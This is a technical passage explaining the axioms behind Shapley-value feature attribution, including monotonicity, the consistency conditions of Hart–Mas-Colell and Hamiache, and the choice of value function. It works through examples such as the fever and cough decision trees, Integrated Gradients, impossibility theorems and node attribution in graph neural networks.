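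Young's list does not include the null player axiom, so the serum measurement's 0 has to follow from the axioms that are on the list. A null player makes the same contributions as in the game where every coalition is worth 0, so it gets the same amount in both games. When every coalition is worth 0, all players are interchangeable and share a total of 0, so each gets 0.

The general proof is an induction on the number of non-zero dividends.

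1. With no non-zero dividends, every coalition is worth 0 and every player gets 0.
2. Suppose the rule agrees with the Shapley value on all games with fewer than $k$ non-zero dividends, and let $v$ have $k$ of them. If player $i$ is missing from some set $T$ with a non-zero dividend, subtract $m(T)\,u_T$ from the game. Player $i$'s contributions stay the same, and the new game has only $k-1$ non-zero dividends, so $i$ must receive its Shapley value.
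3. The players still to settle belong to every set with a non-zero dividend. A coalition that lacks any one of them is worth 0, so they are interchangeable and receive equal attributions. Efficiency fixes the amount, since everyone else's share is already known. ∎

The condition applies to a feature's contributions in the game, which can fall even when the model becomes more sensitive to that feature. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the models $\sqrt{x} + y$ and $x + y$, where $x$ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 and is independent of $y$. The second model is steeper in $x$ throughout this range. For an input with $x = 2$, and with absent features averaged out, $x$ gets about 0.032 in the first model. It gets 0 in the second, because 2 is the average of 1, 2 and 3. They count this as a violation of strong monotonicity, which they define by the slopes of the models. It does not violate Young's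 definition, because the contribution of $x$ to every coalition also fell from about 0.032 to 0.

### Two trees and a cough

The practical case for the condition came from decision trees. Common software ranks features by gain, the total reduction in prediction error from the splits that use each feature. Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) that a feature's gain can fall when the model comes to rely on it more.

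Their two trees predict a score from two yes-or-no features, fever and cough. The first tree splits on fever and then on cough, and returns 80 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The second splits on cough and then on fever, and adds 10 to the first tree's score whenever there is a cough, so it returns 90 for both, 10 for a cough alone and 0 otherwise. Each tree's four leaves hold a quarter of the data each, and the labels match the predictions exactly.

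We can measure gain as the reduction in mean squared error, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) did for an earlier version of the example in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*. The first tree's labels are 0, 0, 0 and 80, with a mean of 20 and a mean squared error of 1,200. Splitting on fever reduces the error to 800, and splitting on cough removes the rest, a gain of 800 for cough. The second tree's labels are 0, 0, 10 and 90, with an error of 1,425. This tree splits on cough first, which reduces the error to 800, a gain of 625. Splitting on fever then removes the remaining 800.

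The SHAP values here are for a patient with both symptoms, with the output averaged over any absent feature. In the first tree, cough raises the expected score by 20 on its own and by 40 when fever is already known. In the second tree, it raises the score by 25 and 45. Both contributions of cough are 5 higher in the second tree, so under strong monotonicity its attribution cannot be lower there.

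| Measure | Cough, first tree | Cough, second tree | Fever, first tree | Fever, second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Saabas method | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| SHAP value | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |

The Saabas method, which also explains single predictions, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in expected output at its split. It's efficient, but it gives cough less credit in the second tree. Lundberg and colleagues attribute this to its use of a single order of the features, but the more exact cause is that the order changes with the tree. If fever came first in both trees, cough would get 40 and then 45, and the inconsistency would not appear in this pair of trees.

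### Is symmetry redundant?

A fixed order can therefore be monotone, which undermines a well-known claim about SHAP. Lundberg and Lee stated that only one additive explanation satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is their name for efficiency, and missingness requires an attribution of 0 for any feature absent from the input being explained. They considered symmetry, the remaining axiom in Young's theorem, redundant in this setting.

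Sundararajan and Najmi refuted the claim with a product of three variables, which is our product game up to scale. The fixed order 1, 2, 3 gives the attributions (0, 0, 6), which sum to 6 as required. Missingness holds trivially because all three features are present. The rule is also strongly monotone. Player 3's attribution, for instance, is always its contribution to {1,2}, so it grows if all of player 3's contributions grow. Yet the rule gives unequal shares to three interchangeable players. Every rule in the Weber set satisfies the same three conditions because it averages marginal contributions with fixed non-negative weights.

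Van Batenburg's thesis gives a similar counterexample with two features, worth 1 each and 3 together. Crediting them in a fixed order splits the 3 into 2 and 1. Van Batenburg also identifies the faulty step in Lundberg and Lee's proof, where they swap the labels of two features and assume the attributions must swap too. This is true only if the rule is symmetric.

Restoring symmetry can make the axioms conflict when an input lacks a feature. Suppose feature 1 is present, feature 2 is absent, and the model treats them alike. Missingness requires feature 2 to receive zero attribution, and symmetry then requires the same for feature 1, so local accuracy fails if feature 1 has raised the output. Van Batenburg avoids the conflict by applying symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present, and proves that, together with local accuracy and missingness, these conditions lead to the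 Shapley value. The conflict may partly result from van Batenburg's interpretation of symmetry, because Lundberg and Lee left their definition incomplete and van Batenburg had to fill in the details in the thesis. The fixed-order counterexample does not depend on how symmetry is interpreted.

None of this affects SHAP's values, since the Shapley value is symmetric anyway. But Lundberg and Lee were wrong to conclude further that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. The faulty version of the theorem still appears in the literature. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), for example, states it without symmetry, five years after Sundararajan and Najmi's correction.

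### Taking a share and leaving

Hart and Mas-Colell's condition concerns one game and a smaller one made from it. Suppose the players in a set $L$ take their attributions and leave, and the players in $R = N \setminus L$ remain. A coalition $S$ of remaining players can still call on everyone in $L$, but has to pay them what the rule would give them in a game with only the players $S \cup L$. Write $v|_{S \cup L}$ for that game. The reduced game is

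$$v^R(S) = v(S \cup L) - \sum_{k \in L} \phi_k\!\left(v|_{S \cup L}\right),$$

and the rule is consistent if $\phi_i(v^R) = \phi_i(v)$ for every player $i$ who remains, whatever the game and whoever leaves.

Suppose player 3 leaves the pairs game, with shares set by the Shapley value. Players 1 and 3 together make 2, and player 3 would get 1 of that in a game between just the two of them, so player 1 alone is worth 2 − 1 = 1 in the reduced game. The same is true of player 2. All three players together make 6, and subtracting player 3's share of 2 in the full game leaves 4 for players 1 and 2. They are interchangeable in the reduced game, so each gets 2, the same as in the original game.

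Reducing the game differs from deleting a feature, because the model still uses the feature that was set aside and only that feature's share of the credit is subtracted from the output. If player 3 were instead deleted from the pairs game, players 1 and 2 would be worth 2 together and get 1 each. An analyst could use the condition to settle one feature's attribution first and then divide what is left, but not to predict the attributions of a model without that feature.

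The Shapley value passes because it splits each dividend $m(T)$ equally among the members of $T$. Members who leave take their shares with them, so a dividend of $m(T)\,|T \cap R|/|T|$ remains for those who stay. Dividing that equally among them gives each the same $m(T)/|T|$ as before. If every member of $T$ leaves, none of that dividend remains.

Consistency of this kind does not single out the Shapley value without help. An equal split among all players also passes: if player 3 leaves the pairs game with 2, the other two have 4 left and get 2 each. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore add a condition for games with only two players, which gives each player its value alone plus half of the surplus:

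$$\phi_i(v) = v(\{i\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left( v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) \right).$$

They prove that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies both conditions. The equal split fails the second condition when two features are worth 39.9 and 0.49 and do not interact, because it gives each about 20.2.

To see why two-player games settle everything, let everyone except $i$ and $j$ leave a game of three or more players. The two-player condition divides the whole of the reduced game, and with the departed players' shares this adds up to $v(N)$, so the rule is efficient. In the reduced game, player $i$ alone is worth $v(N \setminus \{j\})$ minus the shares of all the others in the game without $j$. By efficiency that is $i$'s own share in the game without $j$, or $\phi_i(v^{-j})$. The two-player formula makes the difference between two players' attributions equal to the difference between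 their values alone, so

$$\phi_i(v) - \phi_j(v) = \phi_i(v^{-j}) - \phi_j(v^{-i}).$$

Rearranged, this is the balanced contributions condition, which together with efficiency allows only the Shapley value.

### Claiming part of the surplus

For Hamiache's condition nobody leaves, but the coalitions change in value. Suppose each coalition $S$ looks at the outsiders one at a time and works out the surplus it would make with each, $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) - v(\{j\})$. It then adds a fraction $\tau$ of all these surpluses to its own value. The result is the associated game:

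$$v^*(S) = v(S) + \tau \sum_{j \notin S} \left( v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) - v(\{j\}) \right).$$

A rule satisfies associated consistency if $\phi(v^*) = \phi(v)$ for every game. Here every coalition can deal with every outsider, as if the players were nodes of a complete graph, with an edge between every pair. *GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a later version to explain graph neural networks, in which a connected coalition deals only with its neighbours.

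In the product game, a single player makes no surplus with any one other player, so its value in the associated game is 0. A pair makes a surplus of 6 with the third player, so its value becomes $6\tau$. The full coalition has no outsiders and stays at 6. With $\tau = 1/3$ each pair is worth 2, and the associated game of the product game is the pairs game. Associated consistency therefore requires these two games to have the same attributions, as they do under the Shapley value. This condition rules out the fixed order, which gives (0, 0, 6) in the product game and (0, 2, 4) in the pairs game. It also rules out the Banzhaf value, which gives each player 1.5 in the product game and 2 in the pairs game.

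For the Shapley value, this holds in every game, not just in the example. In a unanimity game $u_T$ with two or more members in $T$, the change assigns the value $\tau$ to the coalitions that lack exactly one member of $T$ and does nothing else. The members of $T$ are still interchangeable, the outsiders are still null players and the total is still 1, so the Shapley values stay the same. If $T$ has one member, the game does not change. By linearity, the result extends to every game.

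We can repeat the operation. If we start from the product game with $\tau = 1/3$, a single player's value stays at 0 after the first step, then rises to 1.33 and 1.78, and approaches 2. A pair's value rises from 0 to 2, then to 3.33 and 3.78, and approaches 4. In the limit a coalition is worth the sum of its members' values, and each member alone is worth its Shapley value.

Hamiache's theorem uses this limit. For $n$ players and any $\tau$ between 0 and $2/n$, the repeated games approach one in which no coalition makes a surplus. The theorem adds two conditions to associated consistency. In a game without surpluses, each player must receive the value it has alone, and the attributions must vary continuously with the game. The first condition determines the attributions in the limit game. Associated consistency keeps the attributions the same at every repetition, so by continuity the original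 game must have those attributions too. The Shapley value satisfies all three conditions, so it is the only rule that does. An equal split among all players also satisfies associated consistency, because the full coalition's value never changes, but it violates the condition on games without surpluses.

| Rule | Strong monotonicity | Reduced-game consistency | Associated consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
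| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes |
| Banzhaf value | yes | no | no |
| Leave-one-out | yes | no | no |
| Fixed order 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Equal split among all | no | yes | yes |

The equal split fails strong monotonicity because it gives player 2 a share of 2 in the ends game, even though player 2 contributes no more there than in a game where every coalition is worth 0. The fixed order passes the reduced-game test as long as the remaining players keep their order.

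### What a claim of consistency covers

In work on feature attribution, a claim of consistency nearly always refers to strong monotonicity, as it does in the SHAP papers. In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) promise "generality as well as consistency" for explanations of search rankings, and the matching axiom is Rank-Monotonicity, which applies Young's inequality to a score for ranking quality. Their proof treats monotonicity as the counterpart of additivity. Either condition can complete a list of axioms that leads to the Shapley value, but the two are not equivalent. Hart and Mas-Colell's meaning and Hamiache's are more likely to appear in work that draws directly on game theory. The word is also used in "boundary consistency", a condition for causally linked inputs, and for the requirement that a group's attribution equal the sum of its members' attributions.

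None of these conditions guarantees consistency in the ordinary sense, where a method gives much the same answer each time. They apply to exact values, but most tools estimate those values. Lundberg and colleagues point out that methods designed for any kind of model have sampling variability, so two runs on the same prediction can differ. Some approximations also no longer satisfy the axioms. Deep SHAP applies the Shapley value layer by layer through a neural network, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that its answer can depend on how the network arranges a calculation. For example, two networks can compute the same function, our product game, but get different attributions: (1.5, 1.5, 3) if the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, and (3, 1.5, 1.5) if it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first.

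Changing the baseline defines a different game, so even exact Shapley values can change. If the baseline for the product model is (0, 0, 1) instead of (0, 0, 0), the third input no longer matters, and the Shapley values are (3, 3, 0) instead of (2, 2, 2). The effect can be large in practice. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2019 study of ranking models by Fernando and colleagues, who found little correlation between the Deep SHAP attributions that different baselines gave for the same query.

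Retraining has a similar effect. Suppose one training run produces the model $6x_1x_3$ and another produces $2(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)$. Both return 6 for the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 for the baseline, but the Shapley values are (3, 0, 3) for the first and (2, 2, 2) for the second. Strong monotonicity does not limit how far player 1's attribution may move between them, because player 1 contributes more to some coalitions in the first model and more to others in the second. It applies to player 2, which contributes at least as much to every coalition in the second model as in the first, but requires only that player 2's attribution not fall.

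## What the axioms leave open: the meaning of a missing input

The four axioms constrain how a rule divides a game's payoff among the features, but the analyst chooses the game, including what the model receives in place of an absent feature. Two analysts can therefore compute exact Shapley values for the same prediction and get different results.

### Three value functions

The baseline value function gives absent features the values of one fixed input $x'$. Two other common choices use the data. Let $X$ be an input drawn at random from the data. The marginal value function, which many authors call interventional, is

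$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{N \setminus S})\right] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

and the conditional value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The marginal version draws the absent features independently of the present ones, so it can combine a patient's age of 8 with a height of 180 centimetres. The conditional version averages only over inputs that match the present features, so it fills in an 8-year-old's missing height with the heights of other 8-year-olds.

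If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions agree, because the present features carry no information about the absent ones. Sarpong and Commey state that the two versions agree only under independence. This is true if they must agree for every model, but they can agree for a particular model, such as a constant one, even when the features are dependent. If the model is linear, the marginal version agrees with a baseline that sets every feature to its average.

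The choice has a large effect even with two yes-or-no features. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a moving company that records whether each applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well. In its data, 50 per cent of applicants are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who don't, 10 per cent are women who don't, and none are women who do. One model recommends every man, and the other recommends only men who lift well. Both models return 1 for a man who lifts well. The table gives his Shapley values under the four value functions that Merrick and Taly compare, and under a fixed baseline of a woman who doesn't lift well.

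| What replaces the absent features | Recommends every man: male, lifting | Recommends men who lift well: male, lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| All combinations equally likely | 0.5, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 0.1, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| Marginal | 0.1, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| Conditional | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |

The totals differ because each row compares the prediction of 1 with a different average. The attributions in the marginal row are the average of the baseline attributions over every applicant in the data, a result that Merrick and Taly prove in general. For the second model, comparing the man with a woman who does not lift well gives (0.5, 0.5), comparing him with a man who does not lift well gives (0, 1), and comparing him with a man like himself gives (0, 0). Weighting these by 10, 40 and 50 per cent gives (0.05,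 0.45).

The choice of baseline can therefore depend on the question being asked. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected loan applicant may want to hear only about things they can change. Age, which they can't change, gets no credit if the baseline applicant is the same age.

Users also need to check which distribution their software uses for absent features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional distribution, but KernelSHAP, their estimator for any kind of model, samples absent features from the marginal distribution.

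### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

In the last row of the table, lifting gets half the credit in a model that never uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi give a more extreme example, in which the model returns $y^2$ and ignores a second feature, $x$. Nearly all the data are split equally between $x=1, y=1$ and $x=1, y=2$. The input to explain, $x=5, y=5$, makes up a tiny fraction of the data. The model returns 25 for this input and about 2.5 on average, so there are about 22.5 points to divide.

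In the conditional game, $y$ alone has a value of 22.5. So does $x$ alone, because every input with $x=5$ also has $y=5$. The two together also have a value of 22.5, so each gets 11.25. In the baseline and marginal versions, $x$ gets 0.

Every axiom still holds for $v$. In the conditional game $x$ is not a null player, since adding it to the empty coalition raises the value from 0 to 22.5. The null player axiom seems to fail only if we read it as a claim about the model, that a feature the model does not use gets 0. The theorem guarantees this only if the value function makes unused features null players.

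Whether the credit is a mistake depends on the purpose. It misleads an auditor who wants to know which features the model uses. But a lender's model can ignore ethnicity and still rely on postcodes that reveal it, and an auditor looking for that would want ethnicity to receive credit. Kumar and colleagues call this question the indirect influence debate.

Linearity can fail in a similar way. Sundararajan and Najmi add a second model that returns $x$, which is 5 here and 1 on average. The sum of the two models has 26.5 points to divide, and $y$ gets 13.25. They compare this with the 22.5 + 0 that $y$ gets when each model is explained separately, with only the feature it uses as a player. The totals differ because the players change. If both features are players throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. The problem still matters in practice,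 because the trees in a forest often use different features.

Symmetry can fail even when the features are independent, and then it fails in the marginal version too. Suppose the model is $x + y$, each feature is either 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the input being explained. If $x$ is 2 in 90 per cent of cases and $y$ in 50 per cent, the attributions are 0.1 for $x$ and 0.5 for $y$. They differ because 2 is more common for $x$, even though the model treats the features alike. This seems acceptable when the explanation is a comparison with the average case.

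The conditional version is harder to defend for the model $100x + y$ with data split equally among (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). It gives $y$ an attribution of about 16.1 at the input (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1). Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 therefore raises the output by 1 but lowers $y$'s attribution by 24, because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$. A reader comparing the two explanations could easily conclude that $y$ lowers the score.

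Attributions in the conditional version also depend on which features are counted as players. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features with mean 0, and they equal 2 and 3, so the output is 6. Each feature gets a share of 3. If an exact copy of the second feature is added to the list, the first feature's share rises to 4, and the second feature and its copy get 1 each, whether or not the model uses the copy. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore differ if one of them included a harmless feature that matched a sensitive one.

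Conditional attributions are also difficult to estimate. If every value of the explained input is unique in the training data, conditioning on any feature leaves only that input, and all features get equal credit regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found nonzero conditional attributions for all seven features that their linear diabetes model did not use. Averaging over nearby patients reduced the sensitivity to sparse data, but the attributions then depended on how close patients had to be to count as nearby.

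Neither data-based version shows whether a feature is related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both among the methods that give credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise. Suppose a scale's reading is 3 above average because the load is 2 above average and the scale has drifted by 1. A model that subtracts the drift from the reading recovers the load exactly. Drift is unrelated to the load, but the marginal version gives it −1. If load and drift are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the conditional version gives it 0.25. Giving drift credit is an error only if the goal is to learn about the load, because the model does use the drift.

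### Inputs that never occur

The marginal and baseline versions avoid crediting features the model doesn't use, but their attributions depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. To find the value of lifting alone, the marginal version has to run the model on a woman who lifts well, even though the moving company has no such applicants.

A third model recommends anyone who is male or lifts well. For every applicant in the data, it gives the same output as the model that recommends every man, but its marginal attributions for the man who lifts well are (0.05, 0.05) instead of (0.1, 0). The attributions differ only because the models give different outputs on an input that never occurs in the data, where training gives no reason to trust either output. The conditional version gives (0.05, 0.05) for both models because it uses only outputs on inputs from the data.

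This is the main disagreement between the two camps. The marginal version explains the function the computer runs, including its behaviour where nobody has tested it. The conditional version explains the function's behaviour on the data, so it cannot distinguish a model that ignores lifting from one that uses it. Kumar and colleagues regard the choice as a catch-22, because the conditional version requires a separate model of how the features depend on one another, in principle for every coalition. A causal value function requires causal knowledge instead.

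### Continuous inputs

With a fixed baseline, dependence between features no longer matters, but the axioms still don't determine a single method when inputs are continuous. The baseline game uses the model's output at only $2^n$ points, the corners of a box between $x'$ and $x$. A method that takes the model itself as input can also use points inside the box. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many such methods satisfy the four axioms, with the null player axiom and symmetry restated as conditions on the model.

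One of them is Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ outputs 216 at the input (5, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). In Baseline Shapley, $x_1$ adds 125 if it is switched from its baseline value first and 216 − 1 = 215 if it is switched second, so its attribution is the average, 170. That leaves 46 for $x_2$. For Integrated Gradients, both partial derivatives at the point $\alpha(5, 1)$ are $3(6\alpha)^2 = 108\alpha^2$, which integrates to 36 over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The attributions are therefore 5 × 36 = 180 for $x_1$ and 1 × 36 = 36 for $x_2$.

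Both answers are Shapley values, but with different players. Suppose every unit is a player, five of them from $x_1$ and one from $x_2$. The model depends only on how many units are present, so the six players are interchangeable and get 36 each. Adding these up by feature gives 180 and 36, the same as Integrated Gradients. For any smooth model, if we divide every feature into smaller and smaller steps and treat each step as a player, the feature totals approach Integrated Gradients.

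Further axioms can separate the two methods. Both satisfy affine scale invariance, so measuring a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius does not change its attribution. Apart from technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that also satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null player condition and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity means that if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its attribution. Replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality leaves only Integrated Gradients. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features. In the cube example, the attributions must therefore have a ratio of 5 to 1, so Baseline Shapley's attributions of 170 and 46 violate proportionality.

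Proportionality is attractive when the features are amounts of the same thing, such as two incomes in one household, and less relevant when they have different units. The methods also run the model on different inputs. If the baseline for a photograph is a black image, Integrated Gradients uses dimmed copies of the photograph, while Baseline Shapley uses images that mix original pixels with black ones. The dimmed copies look more natural, but Integrated Gradients needs a gradient, so it does not work for decision trees.

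### Removing a node from a graph

When the missing input is a node in a graph, the analyst also has to decide what happens to its edges, and there are at least three options. Deletion removes the node and its edges. Blanking keeps the edges and resets the node's features to a baseline, as Muschalik and colleagues do. Cutting removes the node's edges but keeps its features, so the node still counts in the readout but exchanges no messages.

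The two-layer network from the introduction shows how much this matters. Each node of the path 1–2–3 adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. Nodes 1 and 3 start with 1 and node 2 with 0, so the output is 10. The table gives the output when only some nodes are present, before subtracting the output for the empty coalition. Because the path is symmetric, {3} has the same output as {1}, and {2,3} the same as {1,2}. Node 2 alone has the same output as no nodes.

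| Way of removing a node | No nodes | {1} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {1,2,3} | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking, with a baseline of 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | (5, 0, 5) |
| Deletion | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 | (3.17, 3.67, 3.17) |
| Cutting | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 10 | (2.17, 3.67, 2.17) |

Node 2 gets no credit under blanking, because its number is already 0 and it still relays messages. Under deletion and cutting it gets the largest share, because messages cannot pass between the other two nodes without it. Cutting divides only 8 points instead of 10, since the numbers at nodes 1 and 3 stay in the readout even when all the nodes are absent. A chemist who wants to know which atoms' properties matter could reasonably choose blanking, but would need deletion or cutting to learn which atoms keep the signal's route connected.

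Deleting a node, cutting its edges and replacing its features with averages can all produce graphs unlike any in the training data. Deleting a carbon atom from a benzene ring leaves an open chain with the wrong number of bonds at its ends. Cutting the atom's bonds leaves it loose beside the molecule, and averaging its features can create an atom that is part carbon and part oxygen. The network may respond to these unfamiliar structures, and the attributions would then mix that response with the effect of losing the node.

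Suppose a second network matches the first but adds 3 for every node without neighbours. If every training graph is connected and has at least two nodes, the two networks give the same output on all of them. Under deletion, however, the Shapley values become (4.17, 1.67, 4.17), and node 2 goes from the largest share to the smallest. Blanking would still give (5, 0, 5) because it leaves the edges alone, but a network could just as easily respond oddly to blank nodes. A conditional version would average over realistic molecules that contain the atoms that are present, which requires a good model of the molecules.

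### What Bilodeau and colleagues prove

A well-chosen game may still fail to answer the user's question. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on what anyone can infer about a model from the attributions of complete and linear methods. A method is complete, or efficient, if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output over a reference distribution, which may be a single baseline. Linearity here is narrower than the axiom of that name. It requires that when a model is a sum of single-feature terms, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its term were the whole model. For such a model, the two conditions together make each feature's attribution equal to its term's value minus the term's average over the reference distribution.

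Another assumption is that the user asks a yes-or-no question about how the output responds when a feature changes within some neighbourhood of the input. The class of possible models must also be rich enough that a model's behaviour in this neighbourhood does not determine its outputs at the reference points farther away. Neural networks easily meet this requirement.

Suppose an applicant has an income of 60 thousand, the reference income is 40 thousand, and three lending models use only income. Each model's score changes linearly between the values in the table and continues at the same slope above 60 thousand.

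| Model | Score at 40 | Score at 50 | Score at 60 | Attribution to income | Effect of one thousand more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 | −10 | +1 |

Models A and B give the same prediction and attribution, but a higher income helps under A and hurts under B. Models A and C behave identically near the applicant's income, yet the attribution is positive for one and negative for the other. Any complete method gives these attributions, because income is the only feature.

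The theorem makes this precise. Suppose that a user applies some test to the attributions, and that the test answers "yes" with a certain probability. Call its sensitivity the lowest probability of "yes" among all models for which "yes" is correct, and its specificity the lowest probability of "no" among all models for which "no" is correct. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1.$$

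The idea of the proof is to take one model for which "yes" is correct and another for which "no" is correct, and to adjust their outputs far from the input until their attributions match. The test must then answer "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$. Their sum is therefore at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

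This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that attributions mislead for most trained models. It covers Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP. The appendix to the preprint, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), leaves the conditional version to future work. Integrated Gradients satisfies both conditions, so the theorem limits what its attributions reveal but does not show that the axioms conflict. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless summarise it as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, since repeatedly running the model can then work better than a complex attribution method. In the lending example, running the model again with an income of 61 thousand is enough.

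*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) reads the theorem as a consequence of very general assumptions. One of its results shows how a stronger assumption could help. For smooth models, the paper proves that any method that is complete, linear in the usual sense, and gives unused features 0 equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The bound on the remainder also requires that small changes to the model cause only small changes in the attributions. The remainder is small when the model has little curvature. If we knew that a lending model was a straight line, we could divide the attribution of 20 by the distance of 20 and recover the slope exactly.

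Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude instead that completeness and the condition on unused features are too restrictive. They keep only linearity and build attributions from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With two features, one version of their method scores each feature by the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies. This does not solve the problem in the lending example, because income still scores 20 under both models A and B. An unused second feature would get the model's average output.

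*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues with its own impossibility result, which needs only simple functions and one group of correlated features. It proposes giving credit to groups of features. It treats the theorem as a result about highly non-linear models, but model B has only one bend. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also concerns correlated features, but covers rankings across several models instead of the behaviour of one. If two equally good models rely on two features in opposite orders of importance, no single ranking of those features can be faithful to both.

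## The standard axioms applied to the nodes of a graph

Once an analyst has decided how to remove a node, a prediction about a graph becomes an ordinary game with the nodes as players. The Shapley value applies unchanged, and none of the four axioms involves edges. The graph still affects the attributions through the value of each coalition. A symmetric graph produces a symmetric game, and a network whose messages travel only a few edges can produce a game in which most dividends are exactly 0. The examples below use blanking, except where deletion comes up.

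### Mirror-image nodes

For example, a one-layer GNN on the path 1–2–3–4 might multiply each node's number by the sum of its neighbours' numbers, then add the four results in its readout. Each edge's product appears twice, so the output is $2(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4)$. If all four nodes have the value 1 and the baseline is 0, a coalition is worth 2 for each edge whose two ends it contains, and the full coalition is worth 6. Each edge has a dividend of 2, which its two ends share equally, so the Shapley values are (1, 2, 2, 1).

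The two end nodes, 1 and 4, get equal credit, as one would hope, since the path is the same from either end. But the symmetry axiom does not directly require this, because it applies to two nodes only if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. Node 1 adds 2 to the coalition {2} because an edge joins it to node 2, while node 4 has no edge to node 2 and adds 0.

The equality comes from anonymity. Reversing the path swaps node 1 with node 4 and node 2 with node 3 at the same time. The coalition {1,2} becomes {4,3}, which is also worth 2, and every other coalition has the same value as its mirror image. The relabelling leaves the game unchanged, so an anonymous rule must leave the attributions unchanged too.

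This holds for GNNs in general because their aggregation and readout ignore the order of the nodes. Let $\pi$ be a relabelling that preserves both the edges and the node features. As long as the analyst removes all nodes in the same way, $v(\pi(S)) = v(S)$ for every coalition, and therefore

$$\phi_{\pi(i)}(v) = \phi_i(v).$$

Both the edges and the features have to match. If node 4's feature is 2 instead of 1, the attributions become (1, 2, 3, 2).

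The difference between symmetry and anonymity matters when designing a new attribution rule for graphs. In the four-node game, no two nodes are interchangeable and no node is null, so efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom together require only that the attributions sum to 6. Crediting the nodes in the fixed order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives (0, 2, 2, 2). This rule gives the two end nodes different attributions without violating symmetry in this game, although it violates symmetry in others. A designer who wants mirror-image nodes to receive equal attributions therefore has to check anonymity.

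Symmetry is enough when a relabelling swaps two nodes and leaves the rest in place, as with the ends of the path 1–2–3 or two hydrogen atoms on the same carbon atom. In a ring of six identical nodes, rotation takes any node to any other, so anonymity gives each node a sixth of the total. Symmetry alone does not guarantee these equal shares if the game again pays 2 for each edge, because no two nodes in the ring are then interchangeable.

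### Why many dividends are zero

In a network with $\ell$ layers, node $i$ has the receptive field $N_i^{(\ell)}$. Muschalik and colleagues prove that the limited receptive fields make many dividends zero if the readout is linear. Linear here means that the network pools the final representations by a sum or an average and computes the score from the result with a linear output layer.

The argument has three steps.

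1. Treat node $i$'s final representation as a game of its own, $v_i$. Nodes outside the receptive field have no effect on it, so $v_i(S) = v_i(S \cap N_i^{(\ell)})$.
2. Suppose that a set $S$ contains a node $j$ outside the receptive field. The dividend of $S$ in $v_i$ adds and subtracts the values of all subsets of $S$. Pair each subset that lacks $j$ with the same subset plus $j$. The two have equal values and opposite signs, so they cancel and the dividend is 0.
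3. With a linear readout, the game for the whole graph is a weighted sum of the node games plus a constant, and its dividends are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Hence $m(S) = 0$ unless $S$ fits inside the receptive field of a single node.

For a one-layer network on the path 1–2–3–4, the nodes' receptive fields are {1,2}, {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and {3,4}. The dividends of {1,4}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {1,2,3,4} are 0 whatever the network's weights, because no receptive field contains both 1 and 4. The pair {1,3} can have a nonzero dividend, as in the ends game, because node 2 receives messages from both nodes.

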